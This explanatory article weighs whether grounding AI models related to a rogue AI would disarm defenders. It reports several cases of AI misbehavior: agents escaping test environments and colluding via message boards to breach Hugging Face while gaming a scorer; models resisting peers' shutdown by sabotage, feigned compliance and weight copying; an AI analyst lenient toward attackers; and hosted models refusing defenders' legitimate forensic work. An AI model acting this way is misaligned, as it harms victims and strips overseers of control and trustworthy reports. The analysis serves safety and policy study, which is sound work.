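# Whether grounding AI systems during a crisis weakens defense against a rogue AI

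## What grounding means and what is in dispute

Grounding AI systems means temporarily switching off a whole group of them because one has proved dangerous. The term comes from aviation, where a regulator may keep every aircraft of the same type on the ground after a crash until engineers have found the cause. Grounding AI is more complicated because companies and governments use AI to detect attacks, analyze evidence and repair software. If the danger is an AI that breaks into computers, the systems officials want to switch off may be the ones defenders are using against it.

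Suppose a large AI developer finds that one of its models has copied itself to servers the company does not own and is breaking into others from there. The model has become a rogue AI, an AI system acting against its operators' instructions and outside their control. Thousands of companies are using related models: an earlier version, a smaller and cheaper one, and many copies that customers have adapted. Some of those customers are security teams, who use the models to look for the kind of intrusion the rogue AI is committing. Nobody yet knows why the model did this or whether the others would do the same, and the developer has hours to decide which of the related models to leave running.

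No event of 2026 matches this scenario. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began in an internal evaluation and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A month earlier, a US government directive had led to the withdrawal of Anthropic's two most powerful models. *AI is already too powerful* (2026), by the California congressman Ted Lieu, recounts that officials acted because they judged the models' guardrails (the filters and trained refusals that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests) too weak, not because a model had escaped.

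### What grounding covers

Grounding differs from a pause in training, which stops work on future models but leaves those already in use running. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes a campaign for something close to such a pause. Irreplaceable, an advocacy group, wants a halt to all development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. A halt to new releases also lets customers keep the models they already have. Shutting down only the rogue AI takes one system out of service but leaves related models running, meaning those that share its weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model behaves), base model, training data or training method. Grounding takes the related models out of service too, so people lose working tools that have given them no trouble.

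In the scenario, grounding switches off only the models that still obey the developer. It does not affect the rogue AI, whose escaped copies run on other people's machines, where the developer cannot control them. Grounding therefore helps only indirectly, because the related models might otherwise join the attack, be used by the rogue AI, or cause a second emergency if they share the fault that set it off. Much of the disagreement is about how likely these outcomes are.

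The narrowest grounding order covers every copy running on the same weights as the rogue AI, regardless of who is using it or how well it has behaved. A wider order covers the whole model family, including earlier versions, smaller models and adapted copies. The widest covers all frontier models, even those of competitors who had no part in the incident. As the scope grows, defenders lose more of their tools, and the reason for suspecting each additional model generally gets weaker because it has less in common with the rogue AI.

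These choices predate the events of 2026. In *Deployment Corrections*, an early paper on how a developer might withdraw a model already in use, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) borrowed from incident response in cybersecurity and sorted the options into five kinds: restricting particular users, limiting how often anyone can call the model, removing capabilities or features, forbidding certain uses, and shutting the model down. Under their scheme, a developer can also shut down previous versions when it is unclear whether going back to one would solve the problem, which amounts to grounding part of a model family. They also describe allowlisting, where a developer keeps the model available only to named customers.

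The paper describes two hypothetical cases in which companies make opposite decisions about such exceptions. In one, a company finds that agents built on its model are running a campaign to destabilize a small country, and it cuts the number of prompts that users may send. It exempts customers it had already approved for safety-critical work, such as emergency services and energy. In the other, users of a rival's leaked model have learned to defeat a company's filters and are extracting dangerous information, including a process for making airborne rabies. The company considers keeping access for approved customers but decides against it, because the attackers could hack into those customers' accounts and continue. It then calls emergency meetings on whether other models should also be taken off the market. A rogue AI that is already breaking into servers would pose the same threat to any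 account left open for defenders.

### Who could give the order

The developer can act fastest, since it runs the servers. O'Brien and colleagues wanted companies to settle in advance who would decide on a withdrawal and what would trigger one, and some companies have since built parts of this. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes OpenAI's arrangement after the Hugging Face attack, in which an AI monitor reads the written reasoning of other AI agents and alerts staff to anything dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says it aims for a fully autonomous shutdown in severe cases. It also estimates, in hindsight, that the current monitor would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach.

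Anthropic has put more effort into testing whether AI monitors notice sabotage. According to Axios, Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, found that the monitor missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. Both companies' safeguards therefore depend on an AI of uncertain reliability. If that AI belongs to the same family as the rogue model, a developer that grounded the whole family would also shut down its monitor.

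Governments already have some powers. The directive of June 2026 was an export control from the US Commerce Department, and Lieu calls it "a blunt trade instrument" that left officials no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. In November 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had already pointed to gaps in federal preparedness, judging that the administration's AI Action Plan left open questions about implementation and authorities (CNAS 2025). China has gone further in its written policy. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), Chinese authorities class AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and a national standards committee issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services in September 2025.

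### The AI Kill Switch Act

On July 23, 2026, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would give the US government a power designed for grounding AI systems. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would have the Department of Homeland Security require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts, or shut the model down altogether. The rules would apply to systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

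Before using the emergency power, the secretary of Homeland Security must consult the heads of the Commerce Department and of national intelligence, and must find that a "covered incident" has taken place. Covered incidents include sabotage of a shutdown instruction, a model's concealment of its actions from a monitor, and unintended conduct that kills ten people or does $100 million in economic damage. They also include loss of control. One example in the text is a model that gains unauthorized access to its own weights, so the scenario would very probably qualify. The secretary could then order the company to take proportionate action, up to a shutdown, and the company would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day if it defied the order.

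The bill's reach is limited in two ways. First, an incident counts only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is attacking a system on purpose to find its faults), so Broadband Breakfast questions whether the bill would cover an event like the one that prompted it, the Hugging Face breach. Second, the order goes to "the covered entity at issue". Under that wording, the secretary could withdraw the rogue model and probably other large models from the same developer, but could not ground a competitor's models if no incident had occurred there. Grounding all frontier models would require some other authority.

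The bill does not exempt defensive use, meaning the use of AI to detect attacks, analyze evidence, find and patch flaws, or run the response. It exempts only those who operate or offer a system solely for personal, academic or non-commercial purposes. The secretary could still let defenders keep their access, because the order need only be proportionate and the company must be able to suspend some accounts while leaving others alone. When the department writes the rules, it must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether operations that depend on a model could move to a backup system or an earlier version. But this duty does not apply to the emergency order, and an earlier version is a related model, open to the same suspicion as the one withdrawn. Security teams that lost their tools would have little recourse. The company must notify its users as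 far as practicable, but only the company may petition for reconsideration, within 48 hours, and the order stays in force while the secretary takes up to five days to answer.

Lieu defends the design as graduated: "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that officials are "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against an intrusion. He also expects companies to treat the legal minimum as sufficient and stop competing on safety. He has a point about speed, since the secretary must consult two other officials and reach a formal determination, while OpenAI gives its own staff half an hour. The government's power would matter more where a developer had reasons not to act, as a company about to lose most of its revenue would.

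The bill is not law. In late November 2026 it was in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu, newly elected to his party's leadership, wanted it passed before the Congress ended in January. In the Senate, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had prepared a separate kill-switch bill by mid-September, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported no timetable for a vote. AP reported in early December that lawmakers had not agreed on what a final law should include.

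### What containment involves

Whoever orders the grounding, defenders still have to contain the rogue AI, which means finding where it is running, cutting its access, and repairing what it used or damaged. They can use AI in each of the five stages of this work. Monitoring models detect the attack by reading activity logs and other systems' reasoning and flagging what looks wrong. Analysts investigate it by having models sort through more logs than people could read and reconstruct where the rogue AI went. Automated tools cut it off by blocking its credentials and ending its sessions. Models help patch the damage by searching code for the flaw that let it in and drafting a repair. They also help defenders coordinate by condensing reports from many victims into warnings that other companies can act on.

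These stages roughly follow established practice in cybersecurity. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out a similar sequence based on guidance from the US standards agency NIST, but requires defenders to eliminate the threat after cutting off a rogue AI and before returning to normal. Otherwise, dormant copies that the hostile system may have left behind could start up again once the restrictions lift. If a grounding lasts until the last copy is gone, defenders do without the related models during the slowest part of the work.

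Gruetzemacher also separates incidents in which an AI deliberately resists control from accidental ones, such as many agents interacting faster than people can oversee. For accidents he recommends circuit breakers prepared in advance, including emergency shutdowns by regulators. He recommends gradual escalation against a deliberate adversary, which is what the scenario describes. His mildest class of response includes "countermeasure AI deployment", while denying computing power and shutting down networks come only in the next class. The framework is a proposal that no real emergency has tested, but defenders who followed it in the scenario would turn to AI just as a grounding order took some of it away.

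There is no agreed rule for when that moment comes. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organization RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalation among the companies' safety frameworks. They warned that firewalls and malware detection are essential for containment but may not be enough, and that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. They wanted developers to prepare measures that are rapid and flexible. Harm could therefore come from spending a few days settling the scope of a grounding, or from a hasty order that removed the tools for finding the rogue AI.

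The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* partly fills the gap with a scale of warning levels. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in deployed systems. Level 4 includes evidence of strategic concealment and measurable harm, and at Level 5 the control mechanisms have failed and corrective measures no longer work. The scenario would rank near the top. But the scale grades how serious the signs are, so a developer at Level 4 would still have to choose between withdrawing one model and ten.

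### The three claims in dispute

The argument for a wide grounding rests on the claim that related models may join the rogue AI or fail together with it. Engineers use the term "correlated failure" for several systems breaking down together, or in the same way, because of a shared cause. If a fault in training produced the rogue AI, every model from that training might have the same fault, and a model that a security team relied on might help the rogue AI. People who think the fault is specific to one model, or to the task it was doing, have much less reason to withdraw the others.

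The opposing argument is that withdrawing AI systems deprives defenders of tools they need. After the July attack, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", according to Reason. The strength of this argument depends on what the withdrawn models were contributing to containment and whether people or unrelated models could take over that work quickly enough.

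The remaining claim is that users move to another model when theirs is withdrawn. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues expected a shutdown to break customers' applications and send some customers to competitors, and they feared that careful companies would fall behind less careful ones as a result. Some of those customers could turn to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, or parameters, so that anyone with the hardware can run the models. O'Brien and colleagues left such models out of their framework because the restrictions they discuss are "largely unenforceable" there. Once people have downloaded the weights, neither a developer nor a government can recall them.

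## The case for withdrawing every related model

The argument for withdrawing every related model is that these models may share the fault that made the rogue AI dangerous. Defenders give their AI privileged access to the systems they protect, so a faulty AI can do more harm than having no AI. Some of that harm is permanent, whereas a developer can switch a withdrawn model back on.

Developers reuse much of the same data and many of the same methods from one release to the next, so training that taught the rogue AI to break rules when a task was too hard may have taught related models to do the same. After the Hugging Face attack, METR, a research organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, called for investigations that trace such misbehavior to particular training runs. The Decoder reports that METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months. The developer in the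 scenario has hours, so it would have to withdraw related models on suspicion. Nobody has measured how likely a related model is to share a given fault, but even a low probability may justify withdrawal if the possible harm is great enough.

Security work requires the kind of access that an intruder wants. A model that investigates a break-in reads internal logs, a model that cuts off an attacker can disable accounts, and a model that repairs software writes code that runs on the machines under attack. Staff who lose such a model know it and do the work more slowly, but if a faulty model reports that a compromised server is clean, they move on to the next one. The case for withdrawal is weaker where people review what the model does. For example, a monitor that catches half of all intrusions is still useful if staff don't treat its all-clear as final.

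The premise about permanent harm is the weakest of the four. A faulty model could leak customer records or help the rogue AI copy itself to more servers, and nobody could reverse either. But a rogue AI that spreads while defenders read logs by hand, because the related models have been withdrawn, does permanent harm too. The premise supports withdrawal only if those models would cause more permanent harm than they prevent.

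### How a related model could harm the defense

A model related to the rogue AI could join the attack. Their shared training may have given it the same tendencies, or it may read the rogue AI's messages and treat them as instructions. It would not need to break in, because defenders have already given it access to their systems.

A related model could also keep doing its assigned work while protecting the rogue AI, for example by leaving incriminating entries out of a summary or delaying a shutdown that staff had ordered. This would be harder to notice than openly joining the attack, because the output would look like ordinary work.

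A related model with no hostile tendency could still miss what the rogue AI does. If training led both models to treat a certain action as harmless, a related model serving as a monitor would not flag that action when the rogue AI took it.

Finally, the rogue AI could take over a related model. Inputs that defeat its own safeguards may also defeat those of a model with similar training. Log analysis is especially vulnerable because a model investigating an attack has to read what the attacker wrote, including any text meant to redirect the model.

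Defenders could reduce some of these risks by removing models' power to change accounts or code instead of grounding them. A model restricted this way could do much less damage if it joined the attack or fell under the attacker's control. But even a model that can only read logs could give a false all-clear, either to shield the attacker or because it has the same blind spot.

### What happened at Hugging Face

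The attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of many AI agents joining an attack that a few of them had begun. OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string. Its developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all installed software from the same internal store. On July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found that it could leave messages there for others. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages.

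Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. About 700 agents took part in the attack. It began after one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and, a day later, a way to extract files from the company's servers. Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects to help. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board in this period joined.

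Many of the agents recognized in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their assignment. One concluded, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators describe one agent that judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it. They found three to six that considered alerting a human and none that did.

Two findings support the claim that a fault can extend beyond one model. First, a deployed model joined an attack, though in a test and with its filters against hacking requests switched off. About 5 percent of the attacking agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public was already using, while about 95 percent were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Second, new agents built message boards after an earlier cleanup had erased the previous agents' messages. Those agents had already been using the software store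 to communicate in June, and OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy on July 6. The new boards appeared by July 8, a day after OpenAI restarted the tests. The new agents could not read what the earlier ones had written, so whatever led them to build the boards came from their training and their situation.

OpenAI had other reasons to suspect a lasting problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. According to the news site CyberScoop, OpenAI traced the behavior back to May and concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, meaning the models' aims were at fault as well as the barriers around them. Better barriers would not correct the aims of other models that shared the same training. One of the investigators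 called the attack "a major warning shot" in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

### Why the attack proves less than its numbers suggest

The agents were all taking the same test, each with its own task to pass. They worked together on ways to fool the program they thought would grade them, and some risked their own chance of passing to help others. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they had been looking through Hugging Face's data for answers to the test. METR later found that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, because they wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any solution reached in the wrong way. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping their peers. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators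 did not check the classifications in detail.

A model that reads logs for a hospital has no such scorer to fool, so it would lack the main motive for the attack. A similar motive could arise if the hospital told an agent to close every security alert and some could not be closed, but METR's findings don't show how a deployed model would behave then. The agents may also have cooperated so readily because of how OpenAI trained them. A researcher told METR that training had taught them to work with other agents in certain cases. Deployed models with that training might be easier to recruit, but METR did not investigate this. It also did not determine whether the agents would have done anything more harmful, or how the behavior arose.

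The safeguards differed as well. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models operated under reduced safeguards, and OpenAI maintains in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. METR thought the filters against hacking requests would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions, though it did not assess this.

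That reassurance applies least to defenders, who often need those filters turned off. The investigators encountered the filters when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to study the attack. OpenAI then gave them unfiltered access, which METR calls "crucial for our work". Security teams' copies may therefore have fewer guardrails and more access than the copies the public uses.

OpenAI withdrew only the internal model. It deactivated and encrypted that model and closed it to its own researchers, but kept Sol available and supplied it to the investigators. If a few dozen copies joining an attack were enough to justify grounding a deployed model, grounding Sol would have been justified. But OpenAI could reasonably keep Sol available because the copies that attacked were running in a test it could stop, whereas the rogue AI in the scenario is already beyond its developer's control.

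### Whether models would protect the attacker

The Hugging Face agents helped one another to attack. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz have tested whether a model would also resist the shutdown of another. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes their working paper. They gave seven models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, a task that would lead to a second model's shutdown if completed, and all seven acted to preserve the other model. The researchers warned that AI agents might become reluctant to recommend shutdowns or report failures, both of which a monitoring model must do during containment.

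A later version, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, covers eight models. To protect another model, some deliberately introduced errors into their answers, changed settings to disable a shutdown, pretended to comply, or tried to copy that model's weights elsewhere. The researchers had told them about past interactions with the other model but had not told them to protect it. The behavior was stronger when the other model had been cooperative, and the rate reached 99 percent in the most extreme case.

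These situations were invented, and small changes in wording can greatly affect the results of such tests. Fortune (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team studied a related behavior, models scheming to preserve themselves, and found that it nearly vanished when the prompts stopped stressing the importance of the goal. Dawn Song, whose team ran the peer experiments, replied that her prompts contained no such language. The supplement to *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models* reports that her group has since reproduced the effect in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, two tools that programmers use for real work, which makes it less likely that the original software setup produced the result. This does not show how often a model would protect an attacker that a security team had asked it to find.

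The study is also a poor fit for grounding only related models. Its eight models came from six developers, and all of them protected other models. If that carries over to real emergencies, replacing a related model with a competitor's would leave defenders with much the same problem. The result better supports having humans check every AI monitor, or grounding far more than one family of models, than grounding only the models related to the rogue AI.

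There is one real case of investigators relying on a model that had taken part in the attack they were studying. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so METR and Redwood had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 in free credits. The investigators found that Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. For example, one attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under an innocent-sounding description. The Sol agent that wrote this up did not make clear that it was malicious and deceptive. A second Sol agent, asked to review the episode, suggested that the first might have overstated the concern because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

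The investigators saw no specific sign that Sol had lied, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. They worried that reading the transcripts might make Sol more inclined to collude. Sol also made ordinary mistakes, such as overlooking a large amount of data for a chart. The investigation is better evidence about defensive use than the peer experiments, since the work was real and the model was deployed. It documents an unreliable assistant with a lenient view of the attackers, but the investigators still judged that they could not have done the work in the time they had without it.

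### Whether models share blind spots

Sol's leniency could have come from a blind spot it shared with the agents it was reading about. Shared mistakes on exams are simpler to measure. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, and of 71 models to about 14,000 questions on another. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer an average of 42 percent of the time in the larger set of models and 60 percent in the smaller. Chance alone would have produced matches 13 and 33 percent of the time, respectively.

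Comparing only the wrong answers matters because two good models will agree often simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, deal with the same problem by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce. Their measure is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A κ of 0 means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means that they agree completely. Suppose two models each answer 90 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be right on 81 percent of the questions and both wrong on 1 percent, so they would agree on 82 percent. If they actually agree on 91 percent, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure also accounts for each model's confidence in each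 answer.

Goel and colleagues applied this to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. They found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, and Kim and colleagues found the same trend. Both studies used models that are now well behind the best, so if the trend has continued, current models' mistakes are more alike than these studies found.

Models that make the same mistakes are worse at checking each other. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it would have made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself. Goel and colleagues found that all nine models they tested as graders favored models similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. One grader from the Qwen family gave a smaller Qwen model 71 percent and a Llama model 67 percent, although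 on the multiple-choice version of the test the Llama model had scored 51 percent and the Qwen model 41 percent.

The size of the family effect matters most for a decision about grounding. On the larger leaderboard, Kim and colleagues estimated that an average pair of models with different developers and different architectures (network designs) gave the same wrong answer about 40 percent of the time. A shared developer added about seven percentage points, and a shared architecture about eight. Swapping a related model for a competitor's would therefore remove only a modest part of the shared error, at least on exam questions.

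When two Llama models, one of them built on a language model closely related to the other, were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97 percent of the time. That supports withdrawing adapted versions of the rogue AI much more strongly than it supports withdrawing everything its developer has made. But the relationships between models are not always public. A Google model and one from the company Writer matched on more than 99 percent of their joint mistakes, and Kim and colleagues knew of no announced connection between them. An order that listed related models by name could therefore miss one.

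None of these tests involved an intrusion. A model that picks the same wrong answer as another on a chemistry question may still be able to notice the other stealing credentials. The studies measured errors of knowledge and reasoning, so they do not show whether two models share a dangerous tendency. They give defenders a reason not to count a second model's agreement as independent confirmation, but they do not estimate how likely both models are to miss the same attack.

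### The case for a complete halt

If nobody can tell which models share a fault, any boundary drawn around a model family is partly a guess. This is the strongest reason for a wider emergency halt, in which governments stop all the systems that might be dangerous and allow them back as evidence clears them. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California organization that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis argue that governments should be able to coordinate a halt to dangerous AI development and deployment. They describe technical measures for doing so, many of which concern where the specialized chips needed for advanced AI are, who makes them, and what is running on them.

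MIRI proposes a coordinated halt to dangerous AI work in general, a much larger undertaking than grounding AI systems for a few days, but its logic still applies to this scenario. A government cannot find the chips and negotiate with other countries after a rogue AI has escaped, so it must prepare the means to halt AI systems in advance. Once it has those means, it can stop the systems first and investigate afterwards, without having to trust developers' judgment about which of their own products are safe.

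The main objection is that switching off a developer's models does not stop copies running elsewhere. When there are no such copies, a shutdown can do much to stop an attack, as the Hugging Face attack shows. The agents had broken into other companies' systems, but their models were still running on OpenAI's side. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that METR identified as the most important coordinators. METR does not know why, though it thinks an outside process probably ended their runs. The attack had largely died down by the time Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13.

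An order to the developer would not shut down the escaped copies in the scenario. Control over chips would reach further than a model recall, since a government could have the data center cut the power no matter whose model was running there. The government would still need to find the right machines and get the cooperation of the country they were in. A halt broad enough to cover every machine the rogue AI might be using would also shut down the models that defenders were using to look for it.

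## The case that withdrawal disarms the defenders

A grounding order cannot reach the escaped copies of the rogue AI, so it leaves the attacker as capable as before and takes tools away from the security teams hunting for those copies. Opponents of a wide grounding conclude that it does more harm than good unless the related models were likely to act against their users.

They also argue that people working without AI cannot keep up with an AI attacker. An AI agent can try thousands of approaches without rest, and each attempt leaves traces that somebody has to read. OpenAI reports that in the attack on Hugging Face, its agents needed less than 13 hours to get from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator-level access across several. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the IT company noze, reports that investigators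 later recovered 7,677 actions from the busiest day, Saturday, July 11, or more than five a minute.

The strength of these points depends on what AI contributes to a defense and how easily people or other tools could replace it. Hugging Face's response is the most detailed evidence, because the company used AI from the start and found partway through that some models would not help.

### How Hugging Face found the attack

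A large online platform produces far more security warnings than its staff can read, and most are about harmless activity. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to sort these warnings and discovered the intrusion when its system linked several related ones.

However, the system did not rate the threat highly enough to wake anyone. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), a software company's summary of Hugging Face's later technical report, describes an AI security agent that linked the signals but failed to alert the staff on call, which delayed the team. noze is harsher, concluding that the warnings were never combined into a single picture while the attack was under way. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a staff member within minutes on any day of the week.

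This supports the speed argument less than it first appears to. AI detected the attack but rated its severity too low, and the agents did much of their damage over a weekend, when a person might have stopped them sooner. A simple rule that paged someone whenever several kinds of warning coincided might have saved more time than a better model. Still, if a grounding had removed the model that sorted the warnings, staff would have had to find the important ones themselves.

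Hugging Face also did not know whose AI it was fighting. In its disclosure of July 16, three days after the attack ended, the company said it had not identified the model. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a worried customer, and found evidence of its own models' involvement only on July 20. A government that wanted to ground models related to the attacker during the attack would not have known which developer to call. It could have waited or grounded every frontier model, but grounding them all might have shut off the tools that victims were using to discover what had happened.

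### What AI did before and after the cutoff

Hugging Face's security team identified the feature through which the agents had entered, shut it down and cut access to the internal network, according to ZenML. noze puts the last recorded action at 14:14 UTC on July 13, after the team had cut the network. Many of the agents had already stopped by then, for reasons METR could not determine.

The response became famous for its analysis of what the attacking agents had done. Hugging Face ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the timeline, list the passwords and keys the attackers had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. It had first tried frontier models hosted by other companies, but the investigators had to submit real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from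 attackers. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models that refused as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

Hugging Face then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

Accounts differ on whether GLM-5.2 helped to stop the attack or only to study it. Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, told CNBC that the company had contained the attack "very quickly using this model", according to Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*. Fortune (2026) also describes the log analysis first and the expulsion of the attacker afterwards. EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) instead places the model's work in a review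 after the team had contained the intrusion.

Hugging Face's technical report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), helps settle the question. In a passage quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the team says it retrieved some of the agents' own logs from an outside server "during our counter-intervention to stop the intrusion" and based its reconstruction on them. The full analysis therefore cannot have come before the effort to remove the agents. GLM-5.2 may have read some of Hugging Face's own logs earlier, which would reconcile Jernite's account with the others. But the steps known to have ended the agents' access, closing a faulty feature and disconnecting a network, were ordinary.

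AI contributed more to the repair stage of containment. The agents had split stolen data into pieces, scrambled it with a key and compressed it, so an ordinary search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. The investigators used GLM-5.2 to work out the method and find the key, which had leaked into the logs, and they recovered about four times as many secrets. A stolen password that defenders overlook can let an attacker back in, so recovering the secrets was still part of the defense after the agents had gone.

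But Hugging Face had a cruder way to deal with the same problem. By ZenML's account, it replaced all its credentials, including those for systems the agents had not entered directly. That would have locked the agents out even if investigators had missed three-quarters of what they took. According to Rob T. Lee, the former chief of research at SANS, a cybersecurity training organization, the company also rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, because staff could not distinguish the test code the agents had scattered from malicious programs designed to hide in a system. Lee, who helped write an industry review of the incident, recommends rebuilding rather than trying to retrace an attack from evidence that an AI may have partly invented.

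Hugging Face says AI let it do "in hours what would usually take days". Nobody ran the same investigation without AI for comparison, and the company has a commercial interest in open-weight models because its business is hosting them. The estimate is still plausible, because people cannot quickly read 17,000 events full of coded messages. But if most of the analysis came after the team had cut off the attackers, AI shortened the cleanup more than the attack. A delay of days would do far more harm if a rogue AI were still spreading.

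### Why a refusal is not a grounding

Like a grounding, the refusals took away the defenders' chosen AI during an emergency, but the defenders had time to find an alternative. Hugging Face lost the use of a few hosted models for one kind of task, and its system for sorting warnings had already done its job. A grounding could remove a model from every task at once, including detection.

On the other hand, Hugging Face replaced the models that refused with GLM-5.2, a model from a different developer that was good enough to finish the work. An order covering only models related to the rogue AI would leave that option open. Even an order covering all frontier models could hardly disable GLM-5.2 on a company's own servers unless the company agreed to switch it off. The episode shows that a defender with capable engineers and enough hardware can replace a withdrawn model during an incident, but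 it is poor evidence that a hospital or a small business could.

CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* quotes Lukasz Olejnik, a visiting researcher at King's College London, who argues that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers can still get capable models creates an "asymmetric disadvantage". Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, replies that developers should control who gets which abilities instead of abandoning their safeguards. Attackers have tricked models by posing as defenders, so companies have reason to be careful. OpenAI did roughly what Kothari favors by admitting Hugging Face to a program that gives trusted users wider access.

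That solution works because the guardrails exist to keep out dangerous users, and Hugging Face could show that it was not dangerous. During a grounding, the model itself is under suspicion, and checking a security team's identity does not show that the AI it wants to use is safe. Hugging Face itself wrote that the refusals were not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

OpenAI's own response came closer to a grounding, because it withdrew other unreleased models as well as the one that had led the attack. By July 23 it had shut down work on the whole family of internal research models. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model that had led the attack and of models derived from it, and on July 29 it shut down one more version from the same family that it had since identified. A complete withdrawal took more than a week even inside one company.

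Withdrawing these models weakened the defenders very little, because only a small number of OpenAI staff had used them, for research. Meanwhile, OpenAI had other models search its critical infrastructure for weaknesses. A developer can ground one group of models and defend itself with another as long as the defense does not depend on the first group. In the scenario, the defense does depend on the first group, because customers' security teams have built their work around the related models.

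### How far defenders depend on AI

Hugging Face and OpenAI have unusual access to AI, so their habits may not be typical. But AI developers have come to depend on AI for tasks that few people could take over. OpenAI uses an AI monitor to read the reasoning of its agents, and METR needed GPT-5.6 Sol to get through the transcripts of the July attack. In both cases, AI systems produce the material much faster than people can read it. Switching off the models that read it would leave most of it unread, unless the developer also switched off the models producing it.

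AI systems can also help defenders find and repair flaws in software. OpenAI's agents escaped by exploiting flaws that the company JFrog did not know about in Artifactory, its program for storing and distributing software. OpenAI reported the flaws, and JFrog repaired them. In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, the programmer Willison (2026) points out that the notes for the repaired version credit OpenAI staff with eight vulnerabilities. The agents' discoveries thus helped every other company running Artifactory, once someone had reported them. Willison concludes that the best models, without guardrails, will find an exploitable flaw wherever there is one.

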